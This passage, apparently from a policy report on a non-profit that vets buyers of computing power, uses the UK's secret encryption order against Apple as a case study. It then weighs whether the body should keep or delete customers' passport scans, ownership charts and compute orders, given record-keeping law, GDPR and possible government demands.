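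Britain used a technical capability notice, a secret order that makes a company change its services so that the government can use its investigatory powers (Liberty, 2026). The company may not disclose the notice, and the public learned of this one from a leak to *The Washington Post* that February. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* notes that the notice reportedly covered the data of iCloud users anywhere in the world.

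Apple withdrew the feature from Britain instead of building a way in, according to EFF (2025), an American digital rights group. New British users can no longer turn it on, so ten kinds of their data, including backups, photos and notes, are not end-to-end encrypted. Apple says it cannot turn the feature off remotely for existing users, and that they must turn it off themselves to keep their iCloud accounts. It also says it has never built "a backdoor or master key" and never will.

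In August 2025 the US government said Britain had agreed to drop the demand, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*. By October the *Financial Times* had reported that Britain had replaced the notice with a second one, limited to British users. Apple's first legal challenge was dismissed because circumstances had changed, and the company filed another in the summer of 2026.

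The British government had refused to confirm that any notice existed. On 19 November 2026, three judges in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed it in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026), finding that the government had not shown that confirmation would harm national security. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a government spokesperson as saying that Apple had been helping investigators for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and a hearing is due in the first half of 2027. Two days after the ruling, the feature was still closed to new British users, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

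Apple could refuse to build a backdoor because it could withdraw one feature from one country instead. A vetting body could not so easily leave the country where it is based. If its host government had a similar power over it, officials could secretly order it to copy each passport to a second server before encrypting it. The five holders would not notice, because their shares are needed only after the passport is encrypted.

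The non-profit could reduce this risk by publishing its code and installing an update only after three of the five holders have checked and approved it. A secret order to the directors would then not be enough to change the code, because they would have to explain the change to organisations in other countries. An analyst could still photograph a passport on the screen.

### Deleting the files instead

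Deleting passport scans is simpler than dividing a key, and a government cannot seize scans that have been deleted. Suppose the non-profit takes 10 days to vet a customer and deletes the scans 90 days later, once the time for disputes has passed. At any moment it would hold 100 days' worth of scans, roughly 95 per cent fewer than the 1,826 or so days' worth it would hold if it kept them for five years.

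Record-keeping rules limit how much the non-profit can delete, though the five-year rule for US export records may not bind it. If the duty falls only on the data centre in Johor, the non-profit may be free to delete its copy of the ownership chart, but the data centre might then have to keep one. Deletion would then leave the chart with a company that needs American chips and has a strong reason to cooperate with BIS.

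Under the US export regulations, once an American agency has asked for a record, even informally, anyone required to keep that record needs the agency's written permission to destroy it. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years in prison. The non-profit should therefore set its deletion schedule before it accepts its first customer, and suspend deletion of any file that becomes the subject of a valid demand. A court could also order the non-profit to keep future files, much as the Swiss authorities ordered Proton to start recording an activist's IP address.

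The GDPR forbids organisations to keep personal data for longer than they need it, which favours deletion. But a regulator that doubts a conclusion two years later will want evidence, as will a customer trying to prove the conclusion wrong. SecureDNA's database gives manufacturers a signed, dated receipt showing that they screened an order, without reproducing the order. The non-profit could similarly keep a signed record of which documents an analyst checked, when, and with what result.

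It could also keep a hash of each deleted scan. In a dispute, the customer could resend the file, and a matching hash would prove it was the one the analyst had seen. The hash should cover the whole image, because anyone could recover a passport number from a hash of the number alone by trying every possible number. This only works if the customer has kept the file and is willing to send it, so it would help an honest customer more than an investigator.

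The non-profit could delete passport scans after 90 days and keep ownership charts and compute orders for five years, encrypted with the divided key. It needs the orders to notice when a customer splits a purchase between Dublin and Johor. It would have to keep running totals of current customers' orders readable in Dublin, where an Irish court could still demand them.
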